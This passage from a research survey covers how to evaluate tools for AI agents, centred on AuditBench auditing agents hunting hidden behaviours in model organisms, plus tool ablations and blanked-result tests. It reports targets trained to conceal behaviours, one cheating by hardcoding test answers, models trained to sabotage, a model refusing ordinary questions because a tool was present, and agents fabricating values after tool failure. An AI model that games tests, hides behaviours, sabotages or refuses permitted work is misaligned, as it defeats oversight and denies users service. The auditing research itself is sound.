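The researchers used the audit transcripts to identify three causes of the gap. One is that agents underuse good tools. In two thirds of the audits that offered text completion, the investigator never called it. Text completion with an auxiliary model reliably revealed some behaviours in targets taught from documents, but the investigator with the simple tool succeeded on those behaviours only about 15% of the time. It also used prefilling poorly, often choosing opening words that the target would probably have written anyway.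 According to the researchers' *AuditBench* announcement, agents often called a useful tool only 5–10 times before going back to ordinary chat.

Underuse is a poor explanation for why the sparse autoencoder, the logit lens and the activation oracle do not improve results. The investigator calls these tools without inputs and gets results from the same 50 prompts each time, so one call to each is enough.

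Another cause is that a tool's output can distract the agent. Investigators that read Petri's summaries questioned the target only about a third as often as those with chat alone. Half of the investigators with summaries used their questions to test ideas from Petri, such as whether the target wanted to preserve itself, which investigators almost never considered otherwise. Most of Petri's standard scenarios involve opportunities for serious sabotage, but few of the hidden behaviours are related to sabotage.

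Honesty steering was a worse distraction because it often made targets admit to faults they didn't have. The investigator also couldn't ignore the tool, because it replaced the normal chat tool and returned a steered reply alongside the ordinary one for every message.

The third cause is that agents may draw the wrong conclusion from good evidence. One target cheats on impossible programming problems by hardcoding the expected test answers. The sparse autoencoder listed concepts about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but investigators responded with general questions about puzzles and code. Another target becomes more enthusiastic as a conversation continues. Petri's summaries described this directly, but investigators mistook it for sycophancy.

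Better tools for testing a hypothesis may not solve this problem. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) train only a small part of a model on examples of a suspected behaviour. A model that already has the behaviour hidden tends to learn it more readily. The method distinguished seven smaller AuditBench models from the original Qwen3-14B, even though the examples were related to the hidden behaviours rather than exact matches. But an auditor still has to think of roughly the right behaviour first, and Kane and colleagues haven't compared their method with others in a realistic audit.

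The transcripts make all three causes plausible, but they don't show how much each contributes. To test for underuse, a researcher could instruct half the investigators to call text completion at least ten times. If their success rate were no higher than the other half's, the low call rate wouldn't be the main problem.

### What a low call rate can explain

A low call rate dilutes a tool's measured benefit. If the scaffold offers a tool in every run and *c* is the call rate, the availability effect is a weighted average:

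availability effect = *c* × (average effect in runs with a call) + (1 − *c*) × (average effect in runs without one)

If offering the tool changes nothing by itself, the second term is zero. A tool that adds 20 points when the agent calls it, with a call rate of one third, therefore has an availability effect of 20 ÷ 3, or about 6.7 points. A researcher can also divide the availability effect by the call rate to estimate the benefit in runs with a call.

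This reasoning comes from trials in which some people don't take up what the researchers offer them. Howard Bloom set it out in *Accounting for No-Shows in Experimental Evaluation Designs* (1984), for social programmes in which some people with a place never attend. Statisticians use the term "exclusion restriction" for the assumption that an unused offer has no effect.

The next table shows 300 invented runs. The agent calls the tool in 100 of them, and the tool turns 20 of those from failures into successes. In the last column, having the tool available also lowers the success rate by 10 percentage points in the 200 runs where the agent doesn't call it.

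| | Successes without the tool | Successes with the tool, if presence has no effect | Successes with the tool, if presence does harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 runs with a call when offered | 30 | 50 | 50 |
| 200 runs without a call when offered | 75 | 75 | 55 |
| All 300 runs | 105 (35.0%) | 125 (41.7%) | 105 (35.0%) |

When the tool's presence alone has no effect, the availability effect is 6.7 points, and dividing it by one third correctly gives 20 points for calling the tool. When its presence does harm, the availability effect is zero, so the same calculation wrongly suggests that calling the tool is useless. Comparing runs that call the tool with runs that don't wouldn't fix this, because that comparison is confounded. In the middle column, it gives 12.5 points instead of 20.

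In AuditBench, agents called the text completion tool in about one third of audits, and the availability effect was between −0.5 and −1.0 points. Allowing for chance, the true effect on these targets could plausibly be as high as 4 points. If the tool's presence did no harm, the benefit in audits where the agent called it would then be at most about 12 points. A 10-point benefit is therefore consistent with the data, while a 20-point benefit fits poorly.

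By the same arithmetic, missed calls probably don't explain the whole gap. With an auxiliary model, text completion added 22.5 points. If the simple tool had added that much whenever the investigator called it, offering it would have added 7.5 points. So investigators that called the simple tool probably gained less from it, perhaps because they made too few calls or wrote poor inputs.

### When an unused tool changes the answer

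An unused tool can still have a large effect. *When Tools Get in the Way* (Paturi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 500 simple questions, with and without a related tool that couldn't help. For example, models were asked for the capital of Australia when the tool looked up current data such as a city's population. The models answered 98.2% of the questions correctly without a tool and 63.5% with one available.

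The researchers then repeated the experiment with an added short instruction that tools are optional and don't limit which questions a model may answer. The table shows the percentage of correct answers in each condition, and how often the models called the tool in the runs without this instruction.

| Model | No tool | Tool available | Call rate | Tool available, with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
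| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 99.4% | 23.4% | 7.8% | 64.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.6% | 59.4% | 19.4% | 93.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.8% | 65.6% | 26.0% | 93.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 94.8% | 38.0% | 76.0% | 83.6% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 95.8% | 94.6% | 2.4% | 95.2% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 99.6% | 100.0% | 16.0% | 97.6% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite gave 380 fewer correct answers when a tool was available, but it called the tool on only 39 questions, so at least 341 of the lost answers involved no call. Dividing the availability effect by the call rate would give a loss of 974 percentage points per call, which is impossible because the success rate can't fall by more than 100 points. The same calculation gives impossible results for the other two Gemini models. For Llama, it gives a loss of about 75 points, which is possible but could still be wrong.

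Flash-Lite often refused to answer. It could name an anemometer when it had no tool, but with a weather tool it replied that it could only provide weather information. The added instruction recovered 41.0 points for Flash-Lite and 45.6 for Llama. Many of the failures therefore seem to come from models treating the tool as a limit on what they may discuss.

But on questions that did need the tool, the instruction lowered GPT-OSS 20B's call rate from 94.4% to 72.4% and its share of correct answers from 84.6% to 79.8%. It lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's share of correct answers on these questions from 95.4% to 86.8%.

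A successful tool call earlier in the conversation didn't reliably help either. It restored 410 of the 1,056 correct answers that the models had lost when the tool became available, but 232 other answers became wrong. The researchers asked each question only once per condition, so some of these changes may be due to chance, though chance can't explain the much larger drops in the table.

These were short factual questions, and an investigator with a clear task is less likely to decide that a tool limits what it may discuss. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the presence of text completion harmed AuditBench's investigators. A tool's presence could even help, for example if a description of user sampling led the investigator to pose as different kinds of user. A researcher would need evidence that presence has little effect for the agent and task in question before relying on the call-rate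 arithmetic.

### Separating the cost of calling from the benefit

*Are Tools All We Need?* uses the term "tool-use tax" for the accuracy a model loses by having to follow a tool-calling procedure. To measure it, the researchers changed one part of the setup at a time:

1. The model reasons through the problem in ordinary text.
2. It uses the format for tool calls but has no tools.
3. It can call tools, but they return a placeholder instead of a real result.
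4. It can call working tools.

The difference between the first two conditions is the loss caused by the format. The difference between the second and third is the loss caused by the calling procedure, and the difference between the third and fourth is the gain from real results. These three differences add up to the total difference between reasoning alone and using working tools.

The researchers used arithmetic problems with a calculator and factual questions with tools for searching and reading the supplied text. They added related but unhelpful text to both. The table shows each change in percentage points.

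| Problems | Model | Format | Calling procedure | Real results | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Qwen3-4B | −0.6 | −54.2 | +21.4 | −33.4 |
| Arithmetic | Qwen3-32B | −12.8 | −27.6 | +24.8 | −15.6 |
| Arithmetic | GPT-4.1-mini | −4.0 | −37.9 | +27.8 | −14.1 |
| Factual | Qwen3-4B | −3.9 | −14.2 | +15.6 | −2.5 |
| Factual | Qwen3-32B | −0.2 | −1.9 | +1.0 | −1.1 |
| Factual | GPT-4.1-mini | −1.4 | −0.8 | +1.6 | −0.6 |

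The format can hurt results even if the model never makes a call, as it did for Qwen3-32B on arithmetic, so the call-rate calculation can fail in this way too.

The large losses attributed to the calling procedure are harder to interpret. In the third condition, a model calls the calculator and gets nothing useful back, which may confuse it or make it give up. A model with a working calculator doesn't have that problem, so separating the two effects this way may overstate the harm from the procedure and the benefit of real results by the same amount. The total effect doesn't change, because it compares reasoning alone with working tools.

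Of the 780 arithmetic problems that GPT-4.1-mini solved with a working calculator but not with the placeholder, it could solve 744 by reasoning alone.

Some of the loss comes from models stopping too soon. The researchers trained a small classifier to predict when a model had done this, and made the model take another step in those cases. On a separate set of arithmetic problems, this raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy with tools from 50.6% to 69.1%. It made little difference on the factual questions, where most of the errors were on problems the models also failed without tools.

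AuditBench wouldn't detect a general drop in performance caused by the tool-calling format, because its investigator sends every chat message through a tool, even in the baseline. Its comparisons measure the effect of giving one more tool to an agent that already calls tools.

### What the auxiliary model changes

The auxiliary-model versions change more than how often the investigator uses a tool. The auxiliary model also writes the inputs, makes them more varied and produces up to 100 results from one call. This extra work doesn't count against the 25,000-token limit, which covers only what the investigator writes. These versions therefore don't by themselves show that the simple tools were good and the investigator just didn't use them enough.

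The auxiliary model was also Claude Haiku 4.5, so the improvement didn't come from a more capable model. It could still have come from the larger number of samples rather than from prefilling, user sampling or text completion. AuditBench has no configuration in which an auxiliary model sends 100 ordinary chat messages. Such a configuration would show how much of the gain comes from asking more questions.

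*Pando* (2026), a test of tools that examine a model's internal workings, similarly argues that such a tool may appear to reveal internal information when it has only prompted the model more effectively. The researchers therefore recommend comparing the tool with ordinary prompting on an equal budget. When models in their test gave honest explanations, prompting did at least as well as every one of these tools.

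### Would the results hold for other audits?

AuditBench's scoring is generous. In a discussion of the paper, a commenter asked why chat alone succeeded so often against models trained to hide their behaviour. Another commenter, who had talked to the researchers, explained that the training had worked for only some behaviours, and that one correct guess out of ten is an easy standard to meet. An investigator could include common faults such as flattery among its guesses with little evidence.

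Every target also has a hidden behaviour, and wrong guesses carry no penalty, so the benchmark can't show how often a tool would lead an auditor to accuse a harmless model. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a person working with an auditing agent identified three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and flagged neither of two harmless ones. But the sabotaging models weren't trained to conceal their behaviour, and five models are too few for a useful estimate of the error rate.

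Behaviours that researchers train into a model may also be easier or harder to find than those that arise naturally. *Would this change your answer?* (2026), which also judges interpretability tools by how much they help an agent, says it is unclear whether results for one kind carry over to the other. The main AuditBench results cover only one base model, and even for that model they depend heavily on how the researchers trained it.

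*How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) again found that the training method affected which tools seemed to work. Across 19 models with implanted quirks, the logit lens revealed more about those that had kept more of their original general knowledge (correlation 0.76). A tool may therefore fail in a test partly because training damaged the target model.

AuditBench reports that many of its KTO-trained target models were adding invented user messages to the ends of their replies. The researchers traced this to a fault in the training data that affected 11.2% of the examples on average, then retrained the affected models and reran the experiments.

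Commenters also disagreed about what the results mean for interpretability. One saw them as a significant setback because tools that read activations still didn't do better, even though the researchers had trained the targets only to resist confessing when prompted. Another replied that the results count mainly against existing tools, since the range of possible methods is very broad.

Two other sources support the pessimistic view of activation oracles. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, reports that they don't clearly improve agents' performance. In *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, human researchers also struggled to get much useful information from them on safety-related tasks, so the investigator's limited ability may not be the only problem.

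A newer tool has done better. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one model to describe activations in words and another to reconstruct the activations from the description. Agents with this tool outperformed the baselines on an automated test that required a full investigation of a deliberately misaligned model. This shows that reading activations can help an auditing agent, at least with some targets.

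A stronger investigator might close the gap by choosing better inputs, ignoring false leads and forming better hypotheses. AuditBench suggests that careful tool design may matter less as agents improve. But a stronger investigator might also find more through chat alone, leaving less for any tool to add, as with the model-written tools that Lou and colleagues tested in web agents. To find out which effect is larger in auditing, researchers would need to repeat all 13 configurations on the same targets with investigators of different strengths.

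## Replacing a tool with read-only access to the same information

Many tools perform an action and also show the agent part of its environment. Removing such a tool takes away both the action and the information, so an ablation can't show which one the agent needed.

In *SWE-agent* (2024), an early coding scaffold, the agent reads files through a viewer that shows 100 lines at a time. An edit command changes some of those lines and displays the updated file. Without this command, GPT-4 Turbo solved 10.3% of 300 tasks instead of 18.0%. It had to edit through the shell, where changing several lines is awkward and a successful edit usually prints nothing. The agent may have done worse because edits were harder to make, or because it no longer saw their results.

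To separate these explanations, the developers could have kept the agent editing through the shell and shown it the changed lines after each edit. This read-only substitute would restore the view of the file but not the edit command.

### A database agent that can't see table names

Khoeurn and colleagues used a read-only substitute to test QUVI, a text-to-SQL agent that answers questions about a database by writing SQL queries. QUVI works through a semantic layer. *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (2026), a survey, defines a semantic layer as a formal mapping between business concepts and the structure of the database. For example, the layer might link "ordered revenue" to the ORDERED_REVENUE column in a sales table.

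Kim, Khoeurn and Yoon (2026), in *A Semantic-Layer-Mediated Agent for Natural Language to SQL over Heterogeneous Enterprise Databases*, report that QUVI answered 515 of 547 questions correctly on a benchmark of company databases. They credit the semantic layer, but note that it contains knowledge about each database that competing agents didn't have. All three also worked on the later experiment, so they were testing their own tool.

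The agent usually works in three steps:

1. It lists the business terms in the semantic layer. The list includes descriptions but not the real names of tables and columns.
2. It writes a structured request using those terms. A translator turns the request into SQL and returns it with a few rows of results.
3. It reads the real names in that SQL, writes its own final query and runs it, which ends the run.

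The prompt forbids the agent from looking up names in the database's own catalogue, so the translator, which composes SQL, is also the agent's only direct source of real names.

The researchers compared three main versions of the agent:

- **A** is the full agent, with the translator.
- **C** is the ablation, with no translator. The prompt tells the agent to guess the real names from the business terms.
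- **S** has a lookup instead of the translator. For each business term the agent asks about, the lookup returns the real table and column, but it doesn't write a query.

They ran each version three times on questions from the Spider 2.0-Lite benchmark, 135 about SQLite databases and 197 about databases on BigQuery, Google's data warehouse. An answer counted as correct only if its results matched the reference results.

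### Splitting the ablation effect in two

If A, S and C stand for the three success rates, then:

A − C = (A − S) + (S − C)

A − C is the agent's dependence on the translator. S − C is the gain from seeing the real names without help writing the query. When the translator and the lookup reveal the same names, A − S measures what the translator's operation contributes. It is negative if the agent does better with the lookup.

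With Gemini 3.1 Pro on BigQuery, the success rate was 64.8% with the translator, 58.2% without it and 83.1% with the lookup. In percentage points, this gives:

6.6 = −18.3 + 24.9

The ablation's difference of 6.6 points is not statistically significant (p = 0.07), but it is the net result of two larger effects that are. Access to the names raised success by 24.9 points, and getting them through the translator instead of the lookup lowered it by 18.3. A developer who saw only the ablation might conclude that the translator hardly matters, and would miss that the lookup, which the ablation didn't test, was the best option.

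The equation holds for any value of S, because S cancels out. A substitute that gave the agent the answers would raise S, making A − S too low and S − C too high by the same amount. The split is therefore meaningful only if the lookup and the translator reveal the same information.

A − S also doesn't measure what the translator would add for an agent that already had the lookup. In the closest test, the full agent also had a tool for reading the database catalogue. Gemini's success on BigQuery rose from 64.8% to 75.8%, still below its score with the lookup and no translator.

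### When the agent can't guess the names

On the SQLite databases, Gemini's success rate was 80.0% with the translator and 76.8% without it. The difference may be small because the real names were easy to guess. The business term "albumId", for example, corresponds to a column called AlbumId. The databases are also public, so the model may have seen them in training.

The researchers therefore copied the 30 SQLite databases and replaced every table and column name with a code such as "c_06e4c". They left the data and the business terms unchanged. Gemini's success rate without the translator fell from 76.8% to 22.2%, so the ablation effect grew from 3.2 to 56.8 points.

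Yet Gemini scored 87.4% with the lookup and 79.0% with the translator, the same 8.4-point gap as with the original names. The names the translator revealed had become much harder to guess, but the translator was no better than before at helping the agent write queries.

Even the 22.2% overstates how well Gemini could guess, because some descriptions in the semantic layer included sample SQL with the new names. Without the translator, the agent failed all 72 runs on the 24 questions where it saw none of the new names.

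The table gives results for all three models. Success rates are percentages and differences are percentage points.

| Model and databases | Translator (A) | Lookup (S) | Neither (C) | A − C | A − S | S − C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, SQLite | 80.0 | 88.4 | 76.8 | +3.2 | −8.4* | +11.6* |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, BigQuery | 64.8 | 83.1 | 58.2 | +6.6 | −18.3* | +24.9* |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, renamed SQLite | 79.0 | 87.4 | 22.2 | +56.8* | −8.4* | +65.2* |
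| Qwen3.5-27B, SQLite | 59.5 | 64.2 | 51.6 | +7.9* | −4.7 | +12.6* |
| Qwen3.5-27B, BigQuery | 45.0 | 57.9 | 9.6 | +35.4* | −12.9* | +48.2* |
| Qwen3.5-27B, renamed SQLite | 47.4 | 60.7 | 14.8 | +32.6* | −13.3* | +45.9* |
| Qwen3.5-9B, SQLite | 15.6 | 20.7 | 16.8 | −1.2 | −5.2 | +4.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, renamed SQLite | 10.4 | 17.8 | 6.2 | +4.2 | −7.4* | +11.6* |

*An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference. Some differences don't match the success rates exactly because of rounding.*

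The ablation effect ranged from slightly negative to very large, but every model did better with the lookup than with the translator in every setting. Qwen3.5-27B depended heavily on the translator even with BigQuery's original names. Without it, the model ran a final query on only 32 to 39 of the 197 questions.

### Did both versions reveal the same information?

Khoeurn and colleagues searched for real column names in everything the agent saw before its final query. They counted the columns that appeared and calculated what share of the reference query's columns were among them.

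For Gemini on SQLite, an average of 19.7 columns appeared with either tool, including 90% of the needed columns with the translator and 92% with the lookup. On BigQuery, an average of 13.6 columns appeared with the translator, including 92% of the needed ones, and 13.7 appeared with the lookup, including 95%. With neither tool, only 80% of the needed columns appeared on SQLite and 75% on BigQuery.

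Close averages can hide differences in individual runs. In 35 of 411 paired runs on BigQuery, Gemini received fewer of the needed columns with the translator than with the lookup, often after a failed call. In the other 376 pairs, it still did 13.3 points worse with the translator, compared with 16.1 points worse across all 411. Missing column names therefore seem to explain only a small part of the gap, but this comparison is only suggestive because the information the agent received depended partly on its own actions.

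The check also covers only column names. The translator's output included sample rows and working SQL, which the lookup didn't provide. If those extras were useful, the agent with the lookup had less useful information and still did better.

Showing more information isn't always an improvement. The researchers tried another substitute that listed every column in the relevant tables, with descriptions. On BigQuery, Gemini scored 78.2% with this list and 83.1% with the lookup. On SQLite, the much weaker Qwen3.5-9B scored 26.9% with the list and 20.7% with the lookup, though that difference could be chance. A substitute that shows more than the original tool can therefore make operating the tool look more or less useful than it is.

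### Why agents did worse with the translator

In an average run through the 197 BigQuery questions, Gemini solved 41.7 questions only with the lookup and 5.7 only with the translator.

Some of these losses followed failed calls. The semantic layer for BigQuery defines 436 metrics, such as totals and averages, and the translator couldn't produce working SQL for 67 of them. Gemini had queried one of those 67 in 11.0 of its 41.7 losses. Qwen3.5-27B more often ran out of turns, reaching the limit of 20 tool calls in 25.3 of its 41.0 losses.

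In Gemini's largest group of losses, 25.7 per run, at least one translation succeeded, but the agent wrote the final query itself and got it wrong. Its final query reused the translator's output in only about 10 of 197 runs.

The agent's prompt told it to use the translator for exploration and write the final query itself, so this low figure doesn't show that the agent found the output poor. To see whether those instructions caused the losses, the researchers removed the detailed guidance and examples from both prompts and repeated the SQLite runs with Gemini. Success with the translator fell from 80.0% to 76.0%, while success with the lookup stayed at 88.4%, so the guidance probably didn't cause the translator's losses.

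One BigQuery question shows how the translator could hinder the agent. The task was to find which port in a certain region, inside a US state, was most often within range of named storms. The agent needed the names of three tables and got the storm table's name from the first translation. The translator then rejected a request about states because it contained no metric. When the agent added one, the translator dropped the condition about states without reporting it, because the semantic layer had no link between the tables. The agent then tried to look in the catalogue, which ended the run. With the lookup, the agent got all the names in one call and wrote the query itself. It solved the question in all three runs with the lookup and in none with the translator.

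### How much the results vary between runs

When Khoeurn and colleagues reran the full Gemini agent, 19% to 20% of the questions changed outcome between any two runs on SQLite, and 18% to 22% did on BigQuery.

With a 20% flip rate, 197 questions and three runs per version, the standard error from rerunning alone is about 1.8 points. The differences of 18.3 and 24.9 points are far larger. The 6.6-point ablation effect is also more than three times this standard error, so it probably isn't just luck on these questions. It isn't significant in the researchers' test because that test also accounts for how much the translator's effect varies between questions. A different set of questions might show no benefit.

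Flip rates vary widely among other agents. *cua-speedrun* (2026) ran GPT-6 Astra five times on each of 50 computer tasks, and two tasks had mixed results, which implies a flip rate of 1.6%. In *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), a test with business software, Gemini 3.8 Flash solved 480 of 555 tasks in each of two rounds, but the outcome changed on 30 tasks (5.4%). *ReFold* (2026) tests ways of shortening an agent's history. Its results imply flip rates of 10% to 22% for six configurations and 36% for a seventh, which ran closest to the limit on how much text the model can read.

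Some of this variation comes from outside the model. *WatchPoint* traced differences between its runs to servers that started slowly, commands that timed out and file lists that came back in a different order.

### A parser fault that reversed a ranking

Qwen3.5-27B at first appeared to do better with the translator than with the lookup. The model often left out the last closing bracket of a tool call that contained a long query. The scaffold rejected the call, and the model repeated it until it ran out of turns. The fault mainly affected the versions without the translator, which lost 22 to 51 questions per run.

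The researchers changed the parser, the part of the scaffold that reads tool calls, to add missing brackets in every version, and the ranking reversed. Without this repair, they would have credited the translator with a benefit that came from a punctuation error.

Gemini had a different formatting problem, which affected only the translator. It lost about five SQLite questions per run because its calls were still invalid after three attempts. Khoeurn and colleagues counted these failures against the translator. Leaving them out narrows the gap on SQLite from 8.4 to about 5.3 points.

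### What a substitute leaves uncertain

Gemini's formatting failures show that A − S includes more than the effect of what the translator does. The two versions also differ in their prompts, the form of their calls and the amount of text the agent reads. On SQLite, Gemini read about 40,900 tokens per question with the translator and 24,700 with the lookup.

Models can treat the same information differently depending on how they receive it. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026) gave six models identical outputs in different forms. The models adopted a code-running tool's output 40.2% of the time when it came from a tool call, but only 1.8% when it came from the user. For search results, the rates were 75.4% and 77.4%. The available tools also differed between conditions, so presentation may not explain the whole gap for the code-running tool.

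All the text-to-SQL results come from one agent and one family of benchmarks. A translator that handled more metrics and linked more tables might help. The researchers also turned off extended reasoning, which Kim and colleagues had found important to the agent's accuracy. With reasoning on, the agent might make better use of the translator, or write even better queries with the lookup.

*Bounded Semantic Planning and Deterministic Compilation for Reliable Enterprise Text-to-SQL* (Yi Ai, 2026) tested an agent that interprets the question but leaves all the SQL to a compiler. The agent answered 37 of 38 insurance questions correctly in all three runs, compared with 21 for a model that wrote SQL directly. Yi Ai says the experiment doesn't show that the compiler caused the improvement, because the agent also had curated information about the database that the other model lacked.

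Information alone can make models much more accurate. In *Semantic Layers for Reliable LLM-Powered Data Analytics*, Rumiantsau and Fokeev (2026) gave three models a short document explaining a retailer's business terms and data, but no compiler. Accuracy rose by 17 to 23 points. Both work for Cube, which makes semantic-layer software. In Ai's comparison, giving a similar document to the model that writes SQL directly would help show how much the compiler adds.

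### Tools whose information is harder to list

A lookup was easy to build here because the semantic layer already listed the real name behind each term, and one script generated all the substitutes. Other information is harder to match. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) compared project notes placed in the prompt with notes that the agent could open when needed. The content matched in only one of three projects. In the other two, the notes available on demand were about 10 and 18 times as long as those in the prompt.

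On web pages, it can be hard to change what an agent sees without changing how it acts. *ComponentBench* (Guan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5 mini on 2,910 short tasks, such as choosing a date or moving a slider. Given a screenshot and a text description of the page, the model selected items by ID and solved 83.1% of the tasks. When numbered labels on the screenshot replaced the text, it still used IDs and solved 78.5%. Given only a plain screenshot, it had to click by coordinates and solved 48.9%.

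Replacing the text with labels changed only what the model saw. Removing the labels also changed how it had to click, so the further 29.6-point drop could have come from either change, as in an ablation. Where no good substitute exists, researchers can blank the results of real calls, a related test that separates the effect of the information a call returns from the call's other effects.

### When plain ablation is the right test

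Plain ablation is still the right test if the choice is between keeping a tool and having nothing in its place. For example, a company may want to know how well its database agent would work if the translator stopped working. On the databases with coded names, Gemini's success rate would fall by 56.8 points. The lookup's better score is relevant only if the company has already installed the lookup.

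Ablation is also enough when the agent can easily get the same information without the tool. For example, an agent with a shell can still read the same code if its code-search tool is removed.

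## Keeping the tool call but blanking or falsifying its result

Suppose the coding agent searches for a function's name and the researcher returns an empty page instead of the matching lines. The agent still decides to search and writes the request, but it learns nothing about the code. If it fixes the bug as often as with real results, the information from the search wasn't what helped.

The researcher could also return false information, such as lines from an unrelated file. This tests whether the agent relies on what it reads. But a false result can mislead the agent as well as withhold the real information, so a drop in success doesn't show how useful the real result was.

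### How a blank result differs from a placebo

Blanking a tool's result is like giving a patient a placebo in a drug trial. The agent still makes the call but doesn't receive the information that is supposed to help, just as the patient takes a pill without the active ingredient.

But an agent can often see that a result is blank, whereas patients in a good trial can't tell whether they took the placebo. The agent may then call the tool again, rely on what it already knows or give up, and its success rate will reflect that reaction as well as the missing information. A placebo should also be harmless, whereas a false result can have effects of its own.

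The way a result is blanked also matters. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) finds that when a tool returns nothing usable, agents often make up the missing value, and that whether they do depends almost entirely on whether the tool's response signals a failure. Replacing a result with an empty page is therefore a different test from replacing it with an error message.

### Two image agents in five settings

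Guo and colleagues also tested blank results with DeepEyesV2 and Thyme, the two image agents introduced earlier. They compared five settings:

1. **Tools on.** The agent runs as its developers released it.
2. **Tools off.** The same model gets a prompt that forbids code.
3. **Text-only model.** A separate model trains on problems from the same source as DeepEyesV2's, but never sees a tool call.
4. **Call only.** The agent's code stays in the trajectory, but an empty placeholder replaces the result.
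5. **Result only.** The result stays, but the researchers delete the code that produced it.

The problems came from 15 benchmarks covering photographs, text in images, charts and mathematics. Of the problems that DeepEyesV2 solved with tools, 93.2% were also solvable in at least one of the two settings without tools. For Thyme, the figure was 96.0%.

Those percentages give the settings without tools two chances at each problem. Comparing DeepEyesV2 only with its own runs with tools off lowers the overlap to about 85%. Thyme's figure is weak evidence about tool calls, because Thyme called a tool on only 804 of about 28,000 problems. At least 95% of its successes with tools on involved no call.

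Problems that only the agent with tools solved were more common on some benchmarks. On MathVision, a set of visual mathematics problems, they made up 25.7% of DeepEyesV2's successes. DeepEyesV2 also scored lowest on MathVision, so more of those successes may have been lucky answers that the agent would miss on another run.

On the problems where the agents called a tool, the number of repaired answers nearly equalled the number of broken ones overall, as the earlier table showed. The next table breaks down DeepEyesV2's results by type of problem.

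| Problems | Right both ways | Wrong both ways | Repaired with tools | Broken with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 59.1% | 24.8% | 9.0% | 7.2% |
| Text in images | 69.7% | 20.4% | 3.7% | 6.2% |
| Charts | 68.1% | 17.6% | 7.4% | 6.8% |
| Mathematics | 39.8% | 37.1% | 11.4% | 11.6% |

Tools broke slightly more answers than they repaired in mathematics, where there was the most room for improvement. The overall results were similar when the agents were compared with the text-only model, with 9.6% repaired and 10.4% broken for DeepEyesV2, and 7.8% repaired and 7.2% broken for Thyme.

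### Keeping only the call or only the result

Guo and colleagues then measured how often each altered setting led to the same outcome, right or wrong, as the full agent.

| Agent and problems | Tools off | Call only | Result only |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyesV2, photographs | 82.9% | 90.0% | 82.8% |
| DeepEyesV2, text in images | 90.7% | 93.9% | 92.8% |
| DeepEyesV2, charts | 83.3% | 90.8% | 85.8% |
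| DeepEyesV2, mathematics | 76.8% | 82.9% | 77.7% |
| Thyme, photographs | 92.4% | 99.2% | 99.4% |
| Thyme, text in images | 95.9% | 96.5% | 99.0% |
| Thyme, charts | 93.0% | 95.9% | 96.3% |
| Thyme, mathematics | 84.8% | 88.8% | 89.6% |

DeepEyesV2's behavior was closer to normal with the tool call but not its result than with the result but not the call. Thyme showed the opposite pattern. Guo and colleagues conclude that the two agents respond to different parts of the exchange.

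The evidence for Thyme is weak. It called a tool on only 16 of about 7,500 chart problems, yet its outcome changed on 3.7% of all the problems in the result-only setting. Nearly all of those changes must have another cause, such as chance variation between runs, so gaps of less than a percentage point between the two settings mean little.

DeepEyesV2 called a tool on almost every problem, so its results are more informative. But the call-only setting doesn't isolate an empty habit of calling tools, because the code remains in the trajectory and writing it may have helped the model work out the answer.

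Blanking the tool results lowered DeepEyesV2's score on MathVerse, another set of visual mathematics problems, from 52.2% to 48.0%. The drop is unlikely to be due to chance, because with 3,940 problems and about 17% of outcomes changing, its standard error is roughly 0.7 points. Either the results were useful there or the blanks confused the agent.

### Checking a judge's verdicts

The study also shows that a model judge can be unreliable when grading single calls. Guo and colleagues asked Qwen3-VL-30B to label a call a "genuine contribution" only if its result was new, correct and properly used. With tools off, DeepEyesV2 still solved 59.7% of its problems with this label, and Thyme solved 79.4%.

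Those rates are close to the agents' overall results. With tools off, DeepEyesV2 solved 61.7% of all the problems where it had called a tool, and Thyme solved 75.3%. The label therefore did little to identify problems that needed a tool. On one set of photographs, the judge gave all 31 of Thyme's calls this label, but only one answer went from wrong to right with tools on, and four went from right to wrong.

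### A tool can matter even when the agent doesn't need it

An agent that can solve a problem without a tool may still use the tool's result when it has one. Removing the tool wouldn't stop the agent from solving the problem, but falsifying the result could lead it to a wrong answer.

*Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* shows the same thing in language models. The researchers gave 14 models believable but false tool results and looked at questions that each model had answered correctly without a tool in at least two of three attempts. The models gave the false answer 56.4% of the time with web search, 33.5% with a code-running tool and 26.8% with another model that summarised documents. Without a tool, for example, all 14 models could name Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth, but several answered "Albert II" after reading altered search results.

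If the results had been accurate, nobody would have noticed this influence, because the answer would have been right either way. An agent that solves a problem once without a tool may not be able to do so reliably. A tool that raises the success rate on a problem from 60% to 95% is useful, even though a single run without it will probably succeed.

The overlap figures therefore show that the tools opened up few new problems for these two agents. They don't show what caused each answer.

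### Tracing the path from call to answer

Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use*, try to measure that cause. They distinguish three paths from a question about an image to an answer:

- The model answers directly from the original image.
- The model calls a tool that enlarges part of the image, and what the enlarged part shows changes the answer.
- Making the call changes the answer whatever the tool returns, perhaps by making the model more confident in its first guess.

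The experiments intervene at three levels. The policy-level intervention turns the tool off with a different prompt. The trajectory-level intervention replaces every returned image with a random part of the same photograph, a black image or visual noise. The step-level intervention replaces just one returned image, keeping the history and the call fixed.

The table shows the percentage of correct answers on V-Star, a set of 191 questions that often depend on small details in large photographs.

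| Model | Tool on | Tool off | Random parts | Black images | Calls per question, normal and with black images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 83.3 | 83.3 | 83.8 | 82.9 | 1.0, 1.0 |
| Pixel Reasoner | 84.8 | 81.2 | 82.7 | 83.8 | 0.9, 0.9 |
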